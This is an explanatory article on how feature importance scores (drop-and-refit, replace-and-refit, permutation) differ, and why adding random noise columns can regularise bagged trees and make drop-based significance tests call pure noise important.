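# Important or Essential? What Feature Importance Measures Show About a Model's Reliance on Its Inputs

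## Background: three ways to take an input away from a model

Feature importance scores rank the inputs of a prediction model by how much they matter. A doctor might use them to decide whether a blood marker is worth measuring, and a geneticist to find the genes that bear on a disease. Most of these scores compare how well the model predicts with an input and without it. Mentch and Zhou (2022), in *Getting Better from Worse*, argue that people read too much into this comparison, because a column of random numbers can sometimes improve predictions too. Following their argument requires knowing what "without" means, since there are at least three ways to take an input away and they can give quite different scores.

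### Models, errors and noise

A prediction model is a rule that uses known facts about a case to guess an unknown one. Suppose we want to predict the monthly rent of flats, and each flat is a row in a table. The columns of known facts, such as floor area and number of rooms, are the *features*, and the rent is the *outcome*. A learning procedure produces the rule from rows where the rent is known (the *training data*). We write the features as $X_1, \dots, X_p$, the outcome as $Y$ and the rule as $\hat f$, where the hat marks something estimated from data.

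The fair trial of a rule is on *test data*, rows that played no part in training. A flexible procedure can reproduce its training rows almost perfectly, quirks included, and still do badly on the next flat. The usual yardstick is the mean squared error,

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i - \hat f(x_i)\bigr)^2,$$

the average of the squared misses over $n$ test rows. A miss of 200 euros costs four times as much as a miss of 100, whichever direction it goes.

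Two flats with the same area and the same number of rooms can still rent for different sums, so even the best rule leaves some error. Statisticians write $Y = f(X) + \varepsilon$, where $f(X)$ is the part of the outcome that the features determine and $\varepsilon$ is everything else, the noise. The *signal-to-noise ratio* (SNR) compares the variances of these parts:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(f(X))}{\operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon)}.$$

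SNR/(1 + SNR) is then the share of the outcome's variance that the features explain. In Mentch and Zhou's simulations, the SNR ranges from 0.01, where the features explain 1% of the variance, to 2.07, where they explain 67%. When the SNR is near 0.01, many apparent patterns in a small training set are coincidences.

### Trees, forests and regularisation

A decision tree is a rule made of successive splits. The algorithm starts with all the training flats in one group, tries every feature and every cut-off ("area above 80 square metres"), and keeps the split that makes the rents within each of the two resulting groups as similar as possible. It then repeats this within each new group. The prediction for a new flat is the average rent of the training flats in the final group it falls into. In a tree grown to full depth, each final group holds a single training flat, so the prediction is that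 flat's rent, including anything unusual about it.

Bagging, which the statistician Leo Breiman proposed in 1996, averages these oddities away. One draws rows from the training table at random, with replacement, usually until the sample is as large as the original; some flats turn up several times and others not at all. One grows a tree on that sample, repeats the exercise $B$ times, and combines the trees. Liu and Mazumder (2024) describe the combining step as an average when the outcome is a number and a vote when it is a category. For rents, then,

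$$\hat y = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} T_b(x),$$

with $T_b$ the tree grown on sample $b$.

Random forests, which Breiman proposed in 2001, add one restriction to bagging. At each split, the algorithm may consider only a new random subset of the features. The setting *mtry* is the size of this subset. If mtry equals $p$, the total number of features, the forest is just bagging. If mtry is 1, the algorithm splits on a randomly chosen feature and chooses only the cut-off. The restriction makes each tree a little worse, because it sometimes rules out the best predictor, but it also makes the trees less alike, so more of their errors cancel in the average.

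*Regularisation* means anything that restrains a procedure from fitting chance patterns. Ridge regression does it openly. It fits a weighted sum of the features, with weights $\beta_j$, by minimising

$$\sum_i \bigl(y_i - x_i\beta\bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_j \beta_j^2,$$

and the larger the penalty $\lambda$, the closer the weights stay to zero. The rule then underrates real patterns somewhat, and in exchange reacts less to accidental ones, which is a good bargain when the data are noisy. Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Randomization as Regularization*, argue that a low mtry does the same job as a high $\lambda$ without anyone writing down a penalty, and that forests therefore have their advantage over bagging where the SNR is low. Not everyone thinks this covers the whole success of forests. *Why do Random Forests Work?* (2024) reports that the measure of flexibility behind the argument does not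 always track how well a forest predicts.

### Drop, replace, shuffle

We write $X_j$ for the feature being examined, $X_{-j}$ for the other features, and $L$ for the loss on a single case, which here is the squared error. Each score below is the expected loss after some interference minus the expected loss of the original model, so a positive score means that the interference increased the expected loss.

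**Drop-and-refit** deletes the column and trains again. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, call it leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO:

$$\text{Drop}_j = \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(Y, \hat f_{-j}(X_{-j}))\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(Y, \hat f(X))\bigr].$$

The learning procedure, its settings and the rows stay fixed. The model $\hat f_{-j}$ is new, and its table is one column narrower.

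**Replace-and-refit** puts a random substitute $\tilde X_j$ in the column's place and trains again on the altered table, which gives a new model $\hat f^{*}_j$:

$$\text{Replace}_j = \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(Y, \hat f^{*}_j(\tilde X_j, X_{-j}))\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(Y, \hat f(X))\bigr].$$

Replacing a column before refitting the model, rather than deleting it, keeps the number of columns fixed. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) prefer replacement because both models then come from equally complex fitting problems, which makes them easier to compare. A simple substitute is the original column with its values shuffled, though the choice of substitute can change the result.

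**Permutation importance** involves no retraining at all. One scrambles the column in the test data and runs the original model on the result:

$$\text{Shuffle}_j = \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(Y, \hat f(\tilde X_j, X_{-j}))\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(Y, \hat f(X))\bigr].$$

Here the fitted model $\hat f$ itself stays fixed. That makes the score cheap, since training is usually the expensive step.

An invented table of eight flats is enough to show how the scores differ. Each value is the difference from the local average, with area in tens of square metres, rooms as a count, and rent in hundreds of euros. The last column contains the area values, shuffled separately within the training and test flats.

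| Flat | Used for | Area | Rooms | Rent | Scrambled area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | training | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| B | training | 1 | 2 | 3 | −3 |
| C | training | −1 | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| D | training | −3 | −2 | −5 | 1 |
| E | test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| F | test | 3 | 2 | 5 | −1 |
| G | test | −3 | −2 | −5 | −3 |
| H | test | −1 | −2 | −3 | 1 |

The learning procedure is ordinary least squares, which picks the weights with the smallest squared error on the training flats and applies no penalty. On the full table it finds rent = area + rooms, which happens to be exactly right for the test flats too. The scores for area are then:

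| Operation on area | Rule in use afterwards | Test MSE | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | area + rooms | 0 | |
| drop-and-refit | 2 × rooms | 1 | 1 |
| replace-and-refit | 2 × rooms + 0.2 × scrambled area | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| shuffle, no refit | area + rooms, with scrambled area as input | 6 | 6 |

Large flats have many rooms, so when area is removed, the new rule doubles the weight on rooms and loses only the part of area that rooms cannot reproduce. Replacing area raises the error slightly more. The scrambled column happens to correlate slightly with rent among the four training flats, so least squares gives it a weight of 0.2, which raises the error on the test flats. Under other conditions, such an accident can lower the error instead. Shuffling raises the error by far the most, because the old rule still gives area its full weight after the numbers have become meaningless.

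The score of 6 comes from one shuffle; the average over all 24 orders of the test values is 10. This matches Hooker and Mentch's formula for a least-squares rule, in which the expected rise per row is twice the squared weight of the feature times its variance, here 2 × 1 × 5. The formula doesn't include the other features, so the shuffling score would stay the same even if rooms were a near-perfect stand-in for area, as long as the weight didn't change.

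Scrambling also produces odd rows. Flat F ends up with many rooms and a below-average area, a combination that no training flat has. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, give retired children as an example of what shuffling can create. A weighted sum behaves predictably on such rows, but forests and neural networks may not. When Hooker and Mentch simulated data from a known rule with two strongly correlated features, shuffling ranked those two above features with the same true weight.

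The shuffling score can be positive even for a feature unrelated to the outcome. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two features are identical copies, the outcome is unrelated to both, and the model predicts $x_1 - x_2$, which is always zero. After $x_1$ is shuffled, the copies no longer cancel, and the expected squared error rises from 1 to 3. The resulting score of 2 correctly reflects the model's dependence on $x_1$, but it would mislead anyone who took it as evidence that $x_1$ is related to the outcome. Ordinary data show milder disagreements between methods. In the same guide, a forest trained on 731 days of bike rentals has temperature, season, humidity and the passage of time among its six most important features by both shuffling and drop-and-refit, but in different orders.

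### Chance differences and real information

Even a useless feature will rarely score exactly zero, because scores vary with the rows sampled for training and testing. A *significance test* is a procedure for deciding whether a score is too large to be explained by that variation. It starts from a null hypothesis, for instance that the models with and without the feature have the same expected error. Mentch and Zhou use a test that suits forests. They build one forest with the feature and one with the feature dropped or replaced, and measure the difference in their errors. They then swap trees between the forests at random a thousand times, measuring the difference each time. If the feature is irrelevant to the error, it should hardly matter which forest a tree came from, so the original difference should be similar to the thousand others. If it falls among the most extreme 5%, the test rejects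 the null hypothesis and people call the feature significant.

That 5% is the *nominal level*, the rate at which the test should reject a true null hypothesis, provided the test's assumptions hold. Such a rejection is a *false positive*. Anyone who tests twenty useless features at this level should expect about one false positive, which is why Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, insist on a correction when an analysis covers many features. The level protects only against errors about the hypothesis being tested. The null hypothesis above concerns whether the model predicts better with the feature, which is different from whether the feature carries information about the outcome.

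The claim about information needs a definition of its own. Two quantities are *independent* if knowing one does not change the odds for the other, like two tosses of a coin. *Conditional independence* is the same thing once something else is known. Say a neighbour usually takes an umbrella when the morning forecast is bad, and now and then forgets. The umbrella is a decent predictor of rain for someone who has not seen the forecast. For someone who has, it adds nothing. In symbols,

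$$P(Y \mid X_j, X_{-j}) = P(Y \mid X_{-j}), \quad \text{written} \quad X_j \perp Y \mid X_{-j}.$$

A feature of this kind is called a *noise feature*, even if it doesn't look random and is related to other columns in the table. The umbrella tracks the forecast closely but is still a noise feature once the forecast has its own column. Conversely, a feature can be independent of the outcome on its own but informative given the other features. For example, when two switches control one staircase lamp, the position of either switch alone may be useless for guessing whether the lamp is on, but the two positions together determine it. Ewald and colleagues use the logical version of this example to make the same point.

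Scientists are usually looking for conditional dependence. *Semi-knockoffs* (Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial, 2026) defines an important variable as one that provides information about the target beyond what the other features contain, because in a large set of genes some will look relevant only through their correlation with the relevant ones. Ewald and colleagues prove that a non-zero drop-and-refit score implies conditional dependence between the feature and the outcome if the models with and without the feature are both the best possible for squared error.

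Burk and colleagues separate three things an importance score might describe: one fitted model, the learning procedure that produced it, or the relationship in the population from which the data came. Shuffling scores describe the fitted model. Refitting scores describe what a procedure such as bagging does with a table of a given size. They also describe the population only if the procedure produces a model close enough to the best possible one, which nobody has. That is a strong assumption with a few hundred noisy rows and fully grown trees, so a drop in error when a feature is added may not reflect how the feature relates to the outcome in the population.

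## Why adding random noise can improve predictions

Adding a column that cannot contain any information is a simple test of whether lower error means more information. Mentch and Zhou did this with a procedure they call *augmented bagging*. They leave the real features unchanged, append columns of random numbers to the training table, run ordinary bagging on the wider table, and draw fresh random numbers for each new case. When the data are noisy enough, the predictions improve, sometimes by a lot.

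### The simulations

Mentch and Zhou generated tables of 100 rows with five real features. The outcome was the sum of the five plus noise, and they set the noise variance to get the signal-to-noise ratio they wanted. They then added between 1 and 250 features of independent random numbers, grew full-depth trees, and measured the error on 1,000 new rows, repeating each setting 500 times. For comparison, they ran random forests on the five real features with mtry from 1 to 5, where 5 is ordinary bagging.

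At a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 0.01, bagging had the highest error of these forests and mtry = 1 the lowest. Adding noise columns to bagging kept lowering its error, which fell below the best forest's with about 25 columns. The pattern at an SNR of 0.05 was similar but weaker. At 0.09, the error levelled off at around 50 columns, still above the best forest's. At 0.14, it fell until about 50 columns and then began to rise.

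Mentch and Zhou divide the test error by the variance of the noise in the response, so a perfect rule would score 1. A rule that always predicts the training average has an expected score of (1 + SNR)(1 + 1/n), which is 1.02 for n = 100 training rows and an SNR of 0.01. The scores they plot for that SNR are all higher, mostly between 1.05 and 1.125. So although adding noise columns greatly improved the model, it still predicted worse than a constant.

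Mentch and Zhou also tried noise columns that resemble the real features. They picked a real feature $X$ at random, drew an independent standard normal number $Z$, and set

$$N = rX + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z,$$

which has correlation $r$ with $X$. The recipe never uses the outcome, so $N$ is still a noise feature. At the two lowest ratios, columns with $r$ = 0, 0.2 or 0.7 all took bagging past the best forest once there were more than 50 of them, while columns with $r$ = 0.99 helped but fell short. At 0.09, only those with $r$ = 0.7 beat the best forest. As the signal grew stronger, the less correlated columns became harmful one after another. With SNRs of 0.42 and 0.71, error rose with the number of columns for $r$ = 0 and 0.2, and at 1.22 and 2.07 only the near-copies with $r$ = 0.99 did no substantial damage.

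Splitting on a near-copy of floor area separates large flats from small ones almost as well as splitting on area itself. Such a split therefore does little harm when area matters, but it also adds little randomness, which would explain why near-copies helped least in the noisiest data.

Evidence from real data is harder to interpret because nobody knows a real dataset's SNR. Mentch and Zhou therefore added artificial noise to the outcome in 14 datasets, nine with more rows than features and five with fewer. The noise had up to half the variance of the original outcome. As they added more, augmented bagging improved relative to ordinary bagging in every dataset, and in 12 it eventually became the more accurate method. The two exceptions had the most features, 468 and 1,142. Mentch and Zhou suspect that many of these features were already noise, so adding more noise features didn't help. The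 lasso, a linear method that drops unneeded features, kept only about 17% and 4% of the features in these two datasets, respectively.

The 12 successes are limited evidence for two reasons. Because of the added noise, they show how the methods compare as data get worse, not whether unaltered data are often noisy enough for the augmented version to do better. The comparison was also uneven, because Mentch and Zhou tuned the augmented version over 20 combinations (four numbers of columns and five correlations) but did not tune the ordinary bagging procedure.

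### How noise columns displace real features

A noise column can be chosen for a split only by chance, but each added column makes it more likely that one will be. Correlation is a rough guide to how useful a column looks. With 100 rows, the correlation between an independent noise column and the outcome is typically about 0.1 away from zero, and the largest of 50 such correlations is about 0.25. In Mentch and Zhou's set-up at an SNR of 0.01, the true correlations between the real features and the outcome are only 0.05 to 0.07, so the first split will usually fall on a noise column. At an SNR of 0.14, they are 0.18 to 0.23, and the first split could easily fall on either kind of column. At an SNR of 2.07, they are 0.43 to 0.54, and the first split will almost always fall on a real feature.

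Chance matters more further down the tree, where each split uses fewer rows. In a group of ten rows, chance correlations of 0.33 are common, so many of the lower splits can be on noise columns even when the signal is strong.

If a full-depth tree makes some of its splits on noise columns, the single training row that supplies its prediction matches the new case less closely on the real features, and the trees in the ensemble more often reach different rows. The ensemble then averages over more rows, and its prediction moves towards the overall mean. This reduces the effect of random variation in individual rows, but it also shrinks the real differences between cases. The noise columns improve predictions when the first effect is larger than the second.

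The shrinkage is easier to see in a linear model. Mentch and Zhou had earlier studied a linear analogue of the random forest, in which each model adds features one at a time, choosing the best from a random subset, and the ensemble averages the models. If the features are uncorrelated in the training data, a feature's weight in any one model is either its least-squares value $\hat\beta_j$ or zero, depending on whether the model includes it. Its weight in the ensemble is therefore

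$$\gamma_j\,\hat\beta_j,$$

where $\gamma_j$ is the share of models that include it. Noise columns lower $\gamma_j$ in two ways. If the procedure considers two of five columns at the first step, a given feature is eligible 40% of the time; after someone adds 45 noise columns, that falls to 4%. And an eligible feature may still lose its place to a noise column that happens to fit better. This second effect is the one that operates in bagging, where every column is always eligible. It is strongest for weak features.

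Some people use the first effect on purpose. *Closed-Form Beta Distribution Estimation from Sparse Statistics with Random Forest Implicit Regularization* (2025) adds columns with the same value in every row to a table of ticket-pricing data, and reports better generalisation on that data and on a standard set of handwritten digits. The forest cannot split on a constant column, so the column cannot fit anything by chance and can only change how often the forest considers the real features.

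The benefit of averaging also depends on how alike the trees are. If each of $B$ trees has variance $\sigma_T^2$ and any two have correlation $\rho$, their average has variance

$$\rho\,\sigma_T^2 + \frac{1-\rho}{B}\,\sigma_T^2.$$

When the predictions of 100 trees have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average has just over half the variance of a single tree's prediction. At a correlation of 0.2, it has about a fifth. *Random Forests as Statistical Procedures* (2026) explains augmented bagging through this correlation. Extra noise columns make different trees less likely to repeat the same splits on the way to a given case, which weakens the dependence between trees, but they also make the trees less able to detect real differences between cases.

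### In linear regression, noise columns can act as a ridge penalty

Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020) proved in *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data Can Be Zero* that, for linear regression, adding enough noise columns of the right size is equivalent to ridge regression.

Let $X$ be the table of real features, with $n$ rows and $p$ columns. Beside it we put a table $N$ with $q$ columns of independent random numbers, each with mean zero and variance $\lambda/q$, so that the individual columns get smaller as their number grows. Once there are more columns than rows, many sets of weights reproduce the training outcomes $y$ exactly. The *minimum-norm* fit is the set with the smallest sum of squared weights. For a combined table $A = [X\;N]$ its formula is $A'(AA')^{-1}y$, where the prime swaps rows and columns. Since $AA' = XX' + NN'$, the weights on the real features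 are

$$\hat\beta_q = X'(XX' + NN')^{-1}y.$$

The noise enters only through $NN'$, a square table with one row and one column per training case. Each entry on its diagonal is a sum of $q$ squares with mean $\lambda/q$, so it tends to $\lambda$. Each entry off the diagonal is a sum of $q$ products with mean zero. Its variance is $\lambda^2/q$, so it tends to zero. In the limit $NN'$ is therefore $\lambda$ times the identity matrix $I$, and

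$$\hat\beta_q \;\to\; X'(XX' + \lambda I)^{-1}y = (X'X + \lambda I)^{-1}X'y.$$

The last step uses the identity $(X'X + \lambda I)X' = X'(XX' + \lambda I)$. The right-hand side is the ridge solution with penalty $\lambda$. The fit also puts weights on the noise columns, but a new case's random numbers are independent of those in the training cases, so the total contribution of these columns to a new prediction tends to zero.

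There is a more intuitive way to see why this happens. The noise columns can reproduce whatever the real features leave unexplained, $y - X\beta$, and doing so adds about $\lVert y - X\beta\rVert^2/\lambda$ to the sum of squared weights. The minimum-norm fit thus minimises

$$\lVert\beta\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{\lambda}\lVert y - X\beta\rVert^2,$$

which is the ridge criterion divided by $\lambda$. Some of the accidental pattern in the training outcomes ends up in the noise columns, where it hardly affects new predictions.

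An example with one feature shows how shrinkage can reduce prediction error. Suppose the true coefficient is 0.5, the error variance is 4, and $X'X = 4$, as with four training rows where the feature is 1 or −1. The least-squares estimate is right on average, but its variance is 4/4 = 1, so its expected squared error is 1.00. Ridge regression multiplies this estimate by $4/(4+\lambda)$, which is 0.2 when $\lambda = 16$. The variance falls to $0.2^2 \times 1 = 0.04$. The average estimate falls to 0.1, which is 0.4 too low and adds $0.4^2 = 0.16$ to the error. The expected squared error is therefore 0.20.

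| Penalty λ | Estimate multiplied by | Variance | Squared bias | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (least squares) | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| 16 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 60 | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| unlimited (feature ignored) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The best penalty here is 16, which is the error variance divided by the squared coefficient (4/0.25). Adding a thousand noise columns with a variance of 0.016 each would have about the same effect. Most of the gain comes from nearly ignoring the feature, since dropping it entirely reduces the error from 1.00 to 0.25. If the true coefficient were 2 instead of 0.5, the signal-to-noise ratio would be 1 instead of 0.06, and the same noise columns would increase the error from 1.00 to 2.60.

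The number of noise columns also matters. In a simulation with 64 rows and 50 real features, Kobak and colleagues found that adding about 200 noise columns of suitable size came very close to the best ridge fit. But the error first rose as the total number of columns approached the number of rows, and fell only after the total passed it.

One might object that the theorem needs columns with a tiny variance, whereas the columns in augmented bagging vary as much as the real ones. Mentch and Zhou answer this with a result by LeJeune and colleagues on averages of many least-squares fits, each using a random subset of rows and columns. Suppose the real features are uncorrelated and jointly contribute a variance of 1 to the outcome. Let $\alpha$ be the share of columns that each fit uses, $\kappa$ the number of columns per row of data, and $\sigma^2$ the noise variance. For large tables and many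 fits, the expected squared error, leaving out the noise in the outcome itself, tends to

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{1-\alpha^2\kappa} + \frac{\sigma^2\alpha^2\kappa}{1-\alpha^2\kappa}.$$

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Adding as many noise columns as there are real features, while keeping the number of columns used in each fit the same, halves $\alpha$ and doubles $\kappa$. Starting from $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, this cuts the error from 1.00 to 0.81 at an SNR of 0.5, but raises it from 0.29 to 0.52 at an SNR of 2. A constant prediction would have an error of 1 in both cases, so at the lower SNR the model with noise columns beats a constant.

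### A "blessing" for random forests

Mei, Fan and Lv (2026), in *Exogenous Randomness Empowering Random Forests*, make a related claim about random forests, calling noise features a "blessing". To get exact formulas they study idealised trees, whose splits follow the true relationship between features and outcome rather than the training rows. With two-valued features and many trees, the leading part of the forest's variance is close to

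$$\frac{\sigma^2\,2^{S}}{n},$$

where $S$ is the number of splits that two trees share on the way to the same case. For a single tree, the depth of the tree takes the place of $S$. In a simulation with 1,000 rows and 100 features, Mei and colleagues made five features informative. If every feature is eligible, each tree splits on those five first and then on randomly chosen noise features. Two trees rarely choose the same ones from the remaining 95, so $S$ stays near 5 however deep the trees grow. With their noise variance of 1.69, the formula gives a variance of about 0.87 for a single tree of depth 9, and about 0.06 for the forest.

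That is a large reduction, but a forest stopped at depth 5 would have a variance of 0.05 and would already have split on every informative feature. The noise features here mainly reduce the harm from growing the trees too deep. When the forest considers only a random subset of features at each split, the trees split on noise features earlier, so they differ from the first splits onward. This lowers the variance further but usually increases the bias while the trees are shallow.

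Mei and colleagues acknowledge that the blessing comes partly from their idealised splitting rule, and that noise features may have more complicated effects on trees that choose splits from training data. Augmented bagging uses such trees, and noise columns enter them because they happen to fit the training outcomes. The theory leaves out these chance fits, so it supports the idea that noise can make trees less alike but doesn't confirm the rest of Mentch and Zhou's explanation.

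### Where regularisation is not enough

If regularisation were the whole reason why forests beat bagging, any method that regularised bagging to the same degree should do about as well. Liu and Mazumder (2025), in *Randomization Can Reduce Both Bias and Variance*, tested this with augmented bagging. They measured flexibility by the *effective degrees of freedom*,

$$\mathrm{df}(\hat f) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{Cov}(y_i, \hat y_i),$$

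which is large when each prediction closely follows the training outcome of its own row. On two standard artificial problems, they adjusted the number and correlation of the noise columns until augmented bagging had the same degrees of freedom as a random forest. The forest predicted better than ordinary bagging when the data were noisy. The augmented version did not, at any SNR from 0.05 to 6. They had set the noise columns to match the forest's flexibility, though, so some other number of columns might have predicted better. The result tells against degrees of freedom as a complete explanation, and leaves open whether noise columns could have helped in those problems.

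Liu and Mazumder suggest that forests also find what they call hidden patterns. In one example, the outcome rises steadily with a first feature and drops by 1 when a second feature lies between 0.60 and 0.65, as it does in about 5% of rows. Bagging nearly always starts by splitting on the first feature, because that reduces the error most. By the time it splits on the second, the rows in the narrow band are spread over many small groups, and the drop is hard to detect. A forest that considers one randomly chosen feature per split often splits on the second feature while the groups are still large. At an SNR of 6, its test error was 0.029, compared with 0.047 for bagging. Its squared bias was 0.0024 rather than 0.0053, and its variance was 0.0049 rather than 0.0084. Shrinkage can't explain the lower bias. Adding noise columns is also a poor substitute here, because they take splits from both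 features and never force the tree to split on the second.

### When tuning removes the effect

Mentch and Zhou expect the benefit of noise to shrink or disappear in a forest with a well-chosen mtry and tree depth. They do not recommend augmented bagging as a method, because it takes more computation than a random forest and they have no default settings to suggest. In their simulation at an SNR of 0.01, the noise columns beat the forest with the best mtry, but that comparison used only fully grown trees. Even the lowest possible mtry, 1, leaves a fairly flexible model when there are only five features. Tuning the depth as well, with the option of making no split, would have allowed a constant prediction, whose expected score of 1.02 is better than any they plot.

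For a linear model, the augmented fit is a ridge fit in the limit, so it cannot beat ridge regression with the best penalty. Adding noise columns on top of that penalty causes too much shrinkage. In the one-feature example, this would raise the error from 0.20 back towards 0.25. When Kobak and colleagues added more noise columns than was ideal, the best additional ridge penalty turned negative, which means the columns were already causing too much shrinkage. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) also finds that the best additional penalty can be zero or negative when a linear model contains noise predictors.

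Noise columns and a low mtry also partly substitute for each other in forests. *When do Random Forests work?*, a 2025 comparison of forests and bagging, finds that bagging does better relative to forests as the number of irrelevant features grows. Liu and Mazumder added up to five random columns to problems with seven real features and found that the mtry with the lowest bias rose. A small subset of features can easily contain only noise. With seven real and five random columns, this happens to about 15% of random pairs but only 1% of random sets of four.

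Liu and Mazumder also compared the tuning methods on real data without adding noise to the outcome, giving each method 12 settings to choose from. Of the 18 datasets they list, tuning mtry worked best on 15 and tuning tree depth on three, while augmented bagging came first on none. Many of these datasets have a strong signal, which is where noise columns help least. Ordinary bagging often explained more than 80% of the variance, which corresponds to an SNR of at least 4. But abalone and Boston housing, which were also among Mentch and Zhou's 14 datasets, were two of the three where tuning the depth worked best, so even where bagging did benefit from regularisation, tuning the depth helped more than adding noise columns.

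The same noise column can therefore have a positive drop-and-refit score in untuned bagging and a score of zero or less in a well-tuned model, although it carries no information in either case. The positive score can be large enough to be statistically significant.

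## What importance tests report when the features are noise

Mentch and Zhou checked whether noise columns can appear important, using a test from *Scalable and Efficient Hypothesis Testing with Random Forests* (Coleman, Peng and Mentch, 2022) that swaps trees between two forests. When they deleted the columns, the test rejected far more often than its nominal level of 5%, and under some conditions more than half the time. When they instead replaced the columns with random substitutes of the same kind, the rejection rate stayed near 5%.

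### Swapping trees between two ensembles

The test needs two training tables. One contains every feature. In the other, the analyst has either deleted the features under examination, which makes it a *drop test*, or put random substitutes in their place, which makes it a *replacement test*. The steps are the same for both:

1. Grow an ensemble on each table, giving every tree its own random subsample of the rows.
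2. Predict the same test cases with both ensembles and compute the difference in error, $d_0 = \text{MSE}_{\text{altered}} - \text{MSE}_{\text{original}}$. A positive difference means that the model predicts better with the original features.
3. Put all the trees in one pool, deal them out at random into two new ensembles, and compute the difference again. Repeat this $P$ times to get $d_1, \dots, d_P$.
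4. Reject the null hypothesis if the p-value is at most 0.05, where

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : d_i \ge d_0\}}{P+1}.$$

The p-value is roughly the share of random deals with a difference at least as large as the original one. (The algorithm that Mentch and Zhou print has the inequality the other way round. That looks like a slip, since their text rejects when $d_0$ is in the upper tail.)

Suppose there is one test case, with an outcome of 10, and each ensemble has three trees. The original trees predict 9, 10 and 12, and the altered ones predict 13, 14 and 15. The averages are 10.33 and 14, the squared errors are 0.11 and 16, and the difference $d_0$ is 15.89. There are 20 ways to divide the six trees between the ensembles, three in each. None of the other 19 gives a difference this large, because the altered ensemble contains the three worst trees, so the p-value is 1/20. Two ensembles of 100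 trees can be divided in too many ways to count, so the test uses a random sample of the divisions.

The random deals cost almost nothing to evaluate. Let $m_i$ and $m_i^*$ be the two ensembles' predictions for test case $i$. Then

$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i^* - m_i)(m_i^* + m_i - 2y_i).$$

If the two ensembles have the same number of trees, the sum $m_i^* + m_i$ stays the same however the trees are divided between them. One can therefore compute a single number for each tree by weighting its predictions by the second bracket and averaging over the test cases. The difference $d$ is the average of these numbers in one group minus the average in the other. This avoids regrowing trees or deriving a formula for the variance of a forest.

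The null hypothesis is that the two ensembles have the same expected error on the given test cases, where the expectation is over the choice of training data and any randomness in growing the trees.

### Rejection rates for pure noise

Mentch and Zhou kept their usual five real features and added between 1 and 250 noise columns, either independent of the real features or correlated with them. They used 500 training rows and 1,000 test rows. Each ensemble had 100 full-depth trees, each trained on 100 of the 500 training rows, and each test used 1,000 random deals. They repeated the procedure 500 times for each setting, with signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs) from 0.01 to 1.5. They tested all the noise columns together as one block, so the high rejection rates can't come from running many tests at once, and a rejection doesn't single out any one column.

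A test with a true rejection rate of 5% would usually show a rate between 3% and 7% in 500 repetitions. The drop test's rate was often far outside that range, especially at low SNRs. With many noise columns that were correlated with the real features, it rejected in more than 50% of repetitions. At high SNRs, where noise columns tend to increase the error, a test that looks only for improvement should reject less than 5% of the time.

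The replacement test stayed close to 5% at every SNR, for independent and correlated columns alike, as long as the substitutes came from the same distribution as the columns they replaced. This doesn't depend on how well trees predict. Let $X$ be the real features, $N$ the noise columns and $\tilde N$ the substitutes, drawn in the same way as $N$ and without looking at the outcome. Then

$$(X, N, Y) \quad\text{and}\quad (X, \tilde N, Y)$$

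have the same joint distribution. Any learning procedure, good or bad, has the same expected error on both tables. Whatever regularisation the noise columns provide, the substitutes provide it too, and it cancels in the comparison. In the drop test it doesn't cancel, because only one of the ensembles has the extra columns. The argument fails if the substitutes have the wrong distribution, a serious difficulty with real data.

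Even with the right substitutes, the rates were very slightly above 5%. Mentch and Zhou explain that the test is exact only in the limit of large samples, where the trees are nearly independent. In their set-up, two trees from the same ensemble share about 20 of their 100 training rows and the same draw of noise columns, so they are a little more alike than the random dealing assumes.

*Important or Essential?* also warns against treating the drop test's rates as a guide to how often such tests mislead people in practice. The rates depend on the data, the type of model and the power of the test, meaning its ability to detect a difference that exists. A more powerful test would reject *more* often. If the noise columns lower the expected error by exactly one standard error of the measured difference, a one-sided test at the 5% level rejects 26% of the time. With four times as many test cases,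 the standard error halves and the rate rises to 64%. With sixteen times as many, it is 99%. More test data cannot correct this kind of result, because the noise columns really do lower the expected error.

An appendix repeats the experiment with a different test, which Mentch and Zhou adapted from Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues' *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (2020). This test compares the original ensemble's error on one test set with the altered ensemble's error on another, without swapping trees. It divides the difference between the errors by the standard error of that difference. The two test sets are independent, so the variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances. The test rejects the null hypothesis if the result falls far enough into the tail of a normal distribution.

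The drop version of this split-sample test also rejected too often, though no rate was far above 30%. Its rates were lower than those of the tree-swapping test when the noise columns were correlated, but higher over a wider range of SNRs when the columns were independent. The replacement version did not reject more than 5% of the time, again provided that the substitutes had the right distribution.

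Separate test sets make small improvements hard to detect because the unpredictable part of the outcome no longer cancels when the two models' errors are compared. With normal noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and 1,000 cases in each test set, the difference in errors has a standard error of about $0.06\sigma^2$ even if both models are perfect. An improvement must be about a tenth of the noise variance for the test to detect it half the time. Noise columns often pass even this test, which suggests that their effect on bagging is not marginal.

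### Extrinsic and intrinsic importance

The drop test's null hypothesis is that the columns make no difference to the expected error of bagged trees. At a low SNR they do make a difference, so the test correctly rejects the hypothesis, and Mentch and Zhou do not conclude that the test is faulty. The mistake is to treat evidence that the features improve this model as evidence that they contain information about the outcome that the other features lack.

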